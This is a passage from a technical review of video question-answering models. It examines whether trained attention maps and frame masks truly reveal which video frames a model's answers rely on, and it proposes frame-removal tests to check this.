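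Yet where the attention falls is still only weakly related to whether the answer is correct. GroundFormer had a well-placed segment on 33.7 per cent of all questions, including 34.8 per cent of those it answered correctly and 31.9 per cent of those it answered incorrectly. The gap is about as small as it was for the older models. The frames also exchange information before this step, which makes the attention weights harder to interpret.

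Grounding scores and answer accuracy can move in opposite directions. *ASSEMBLE* (2026) reports that further training improved localisation and grounded-answer accuracy on NExT-GQA but slightly lowered answer accuracy. In *EG-VQA* (2026), the two improved together. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy from 28.0 to 36.2 per cent but barely improved the model's stated evidence. Adding a reward for the evidence raised accuracy to 42.7 per cent and greatly improved the evidence. Learning to state evidence can thus help a model answer correctly, although this doesn't show that each answer depends on the evidence stated with it.

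### What trained attention can still show

Training attention to match labels makes a match less informative. In an ordinary model, training pushes attention towards the labelled segment only if attending to it helps with the task, so a peak there is some evidence that the model used the segment. After training on the labels, a peak may appear there whether or not the answer depends on those frames. Pruthi and colleagues showed the reverse case, in which training removed attention from words that the model still used.

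Suppose, with invented numbers, that in an ordinary model attention peaks in the labelled segment for 60 per cent of the answers that rely on it and 20 per cent of those that don't. A peak there then triples the odds that an answer relies on the segment. If training raises the figures to 90 and 75 per cent, a peak multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The attention maps look much better, but an analyst learns less from them about whether an answer relies on the segment. Training could also make more of the answers rely on the segment, and peaks there would then be more common for that reason.

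Frame-removal tests could distinguish the two outcomes. Researchers would train two models that differ only in whether the attention objective is used. If the objective makes answers more grounded, the extra loss from blanking the labelled frames instead of other frames should be larger in the model trained with it. Checking whether attention predicts the loss on individual questions would show if the maps are still informative.

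This problem affects the 2026 methods to different degrees. CAVE and *Attend to Evidence* train attention on human labels, so agreement with those labels only weakly suggests that the model relies on the labelled evidence. VideoCFR's reward makes agreement with its own estimate of the important frames similarly uninformative. APPO doesn't train attention to match a target, but it assumes that attention identifies useful frames, so it can't test that assumption.

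### When a mask limits what the model can use

One reply is that a mask can restrict which frames the model answers from, as well as describe its behaviour. If the model selects frames first and then answers using only those frames, the rest of the video can't have influenced the answer directly. This argument holds only under three conditions.

The mask has to remove the other frames completely, and a Gaussian curve doesn't, because it never reaches zero. In the kitchen clip, a curve centred on second 25 with a width of 10 seconds still gives second 5 a weight of $e^{-2}$, or 14 per cent of the peak. That may be enough for the model to detect the cup on the counter.

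The selected frames must also not carry information from the other frames, which can happen if frames exchange information before the mask applies. The answering step must not receive a summary or any other text from a step that had access to the whole video.

Finally, the choice of frames must not give away the answer. DiffGround meets the first two conditions, because its answering step receives only eight separate images, the question and the options. But an earlier step suggests likely answers from the question, the options and a few frames from across the video, and the system then searches for frames that match those answers. If the earlier step merely guesses "a cup", the search may return the frame with the cup on the counter. The answering step would then rely on a frame chosen because of the guess.

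When all three conditions hold, any visual information behind the answer must have come from the selected frames. For DiffGround, that would mean all eight frames, not just the one or two that the model lists as evidence. The answer could still come from the wording of the question alone. To rule that out, researchers would have to blank the selected frames and run the answering step again.
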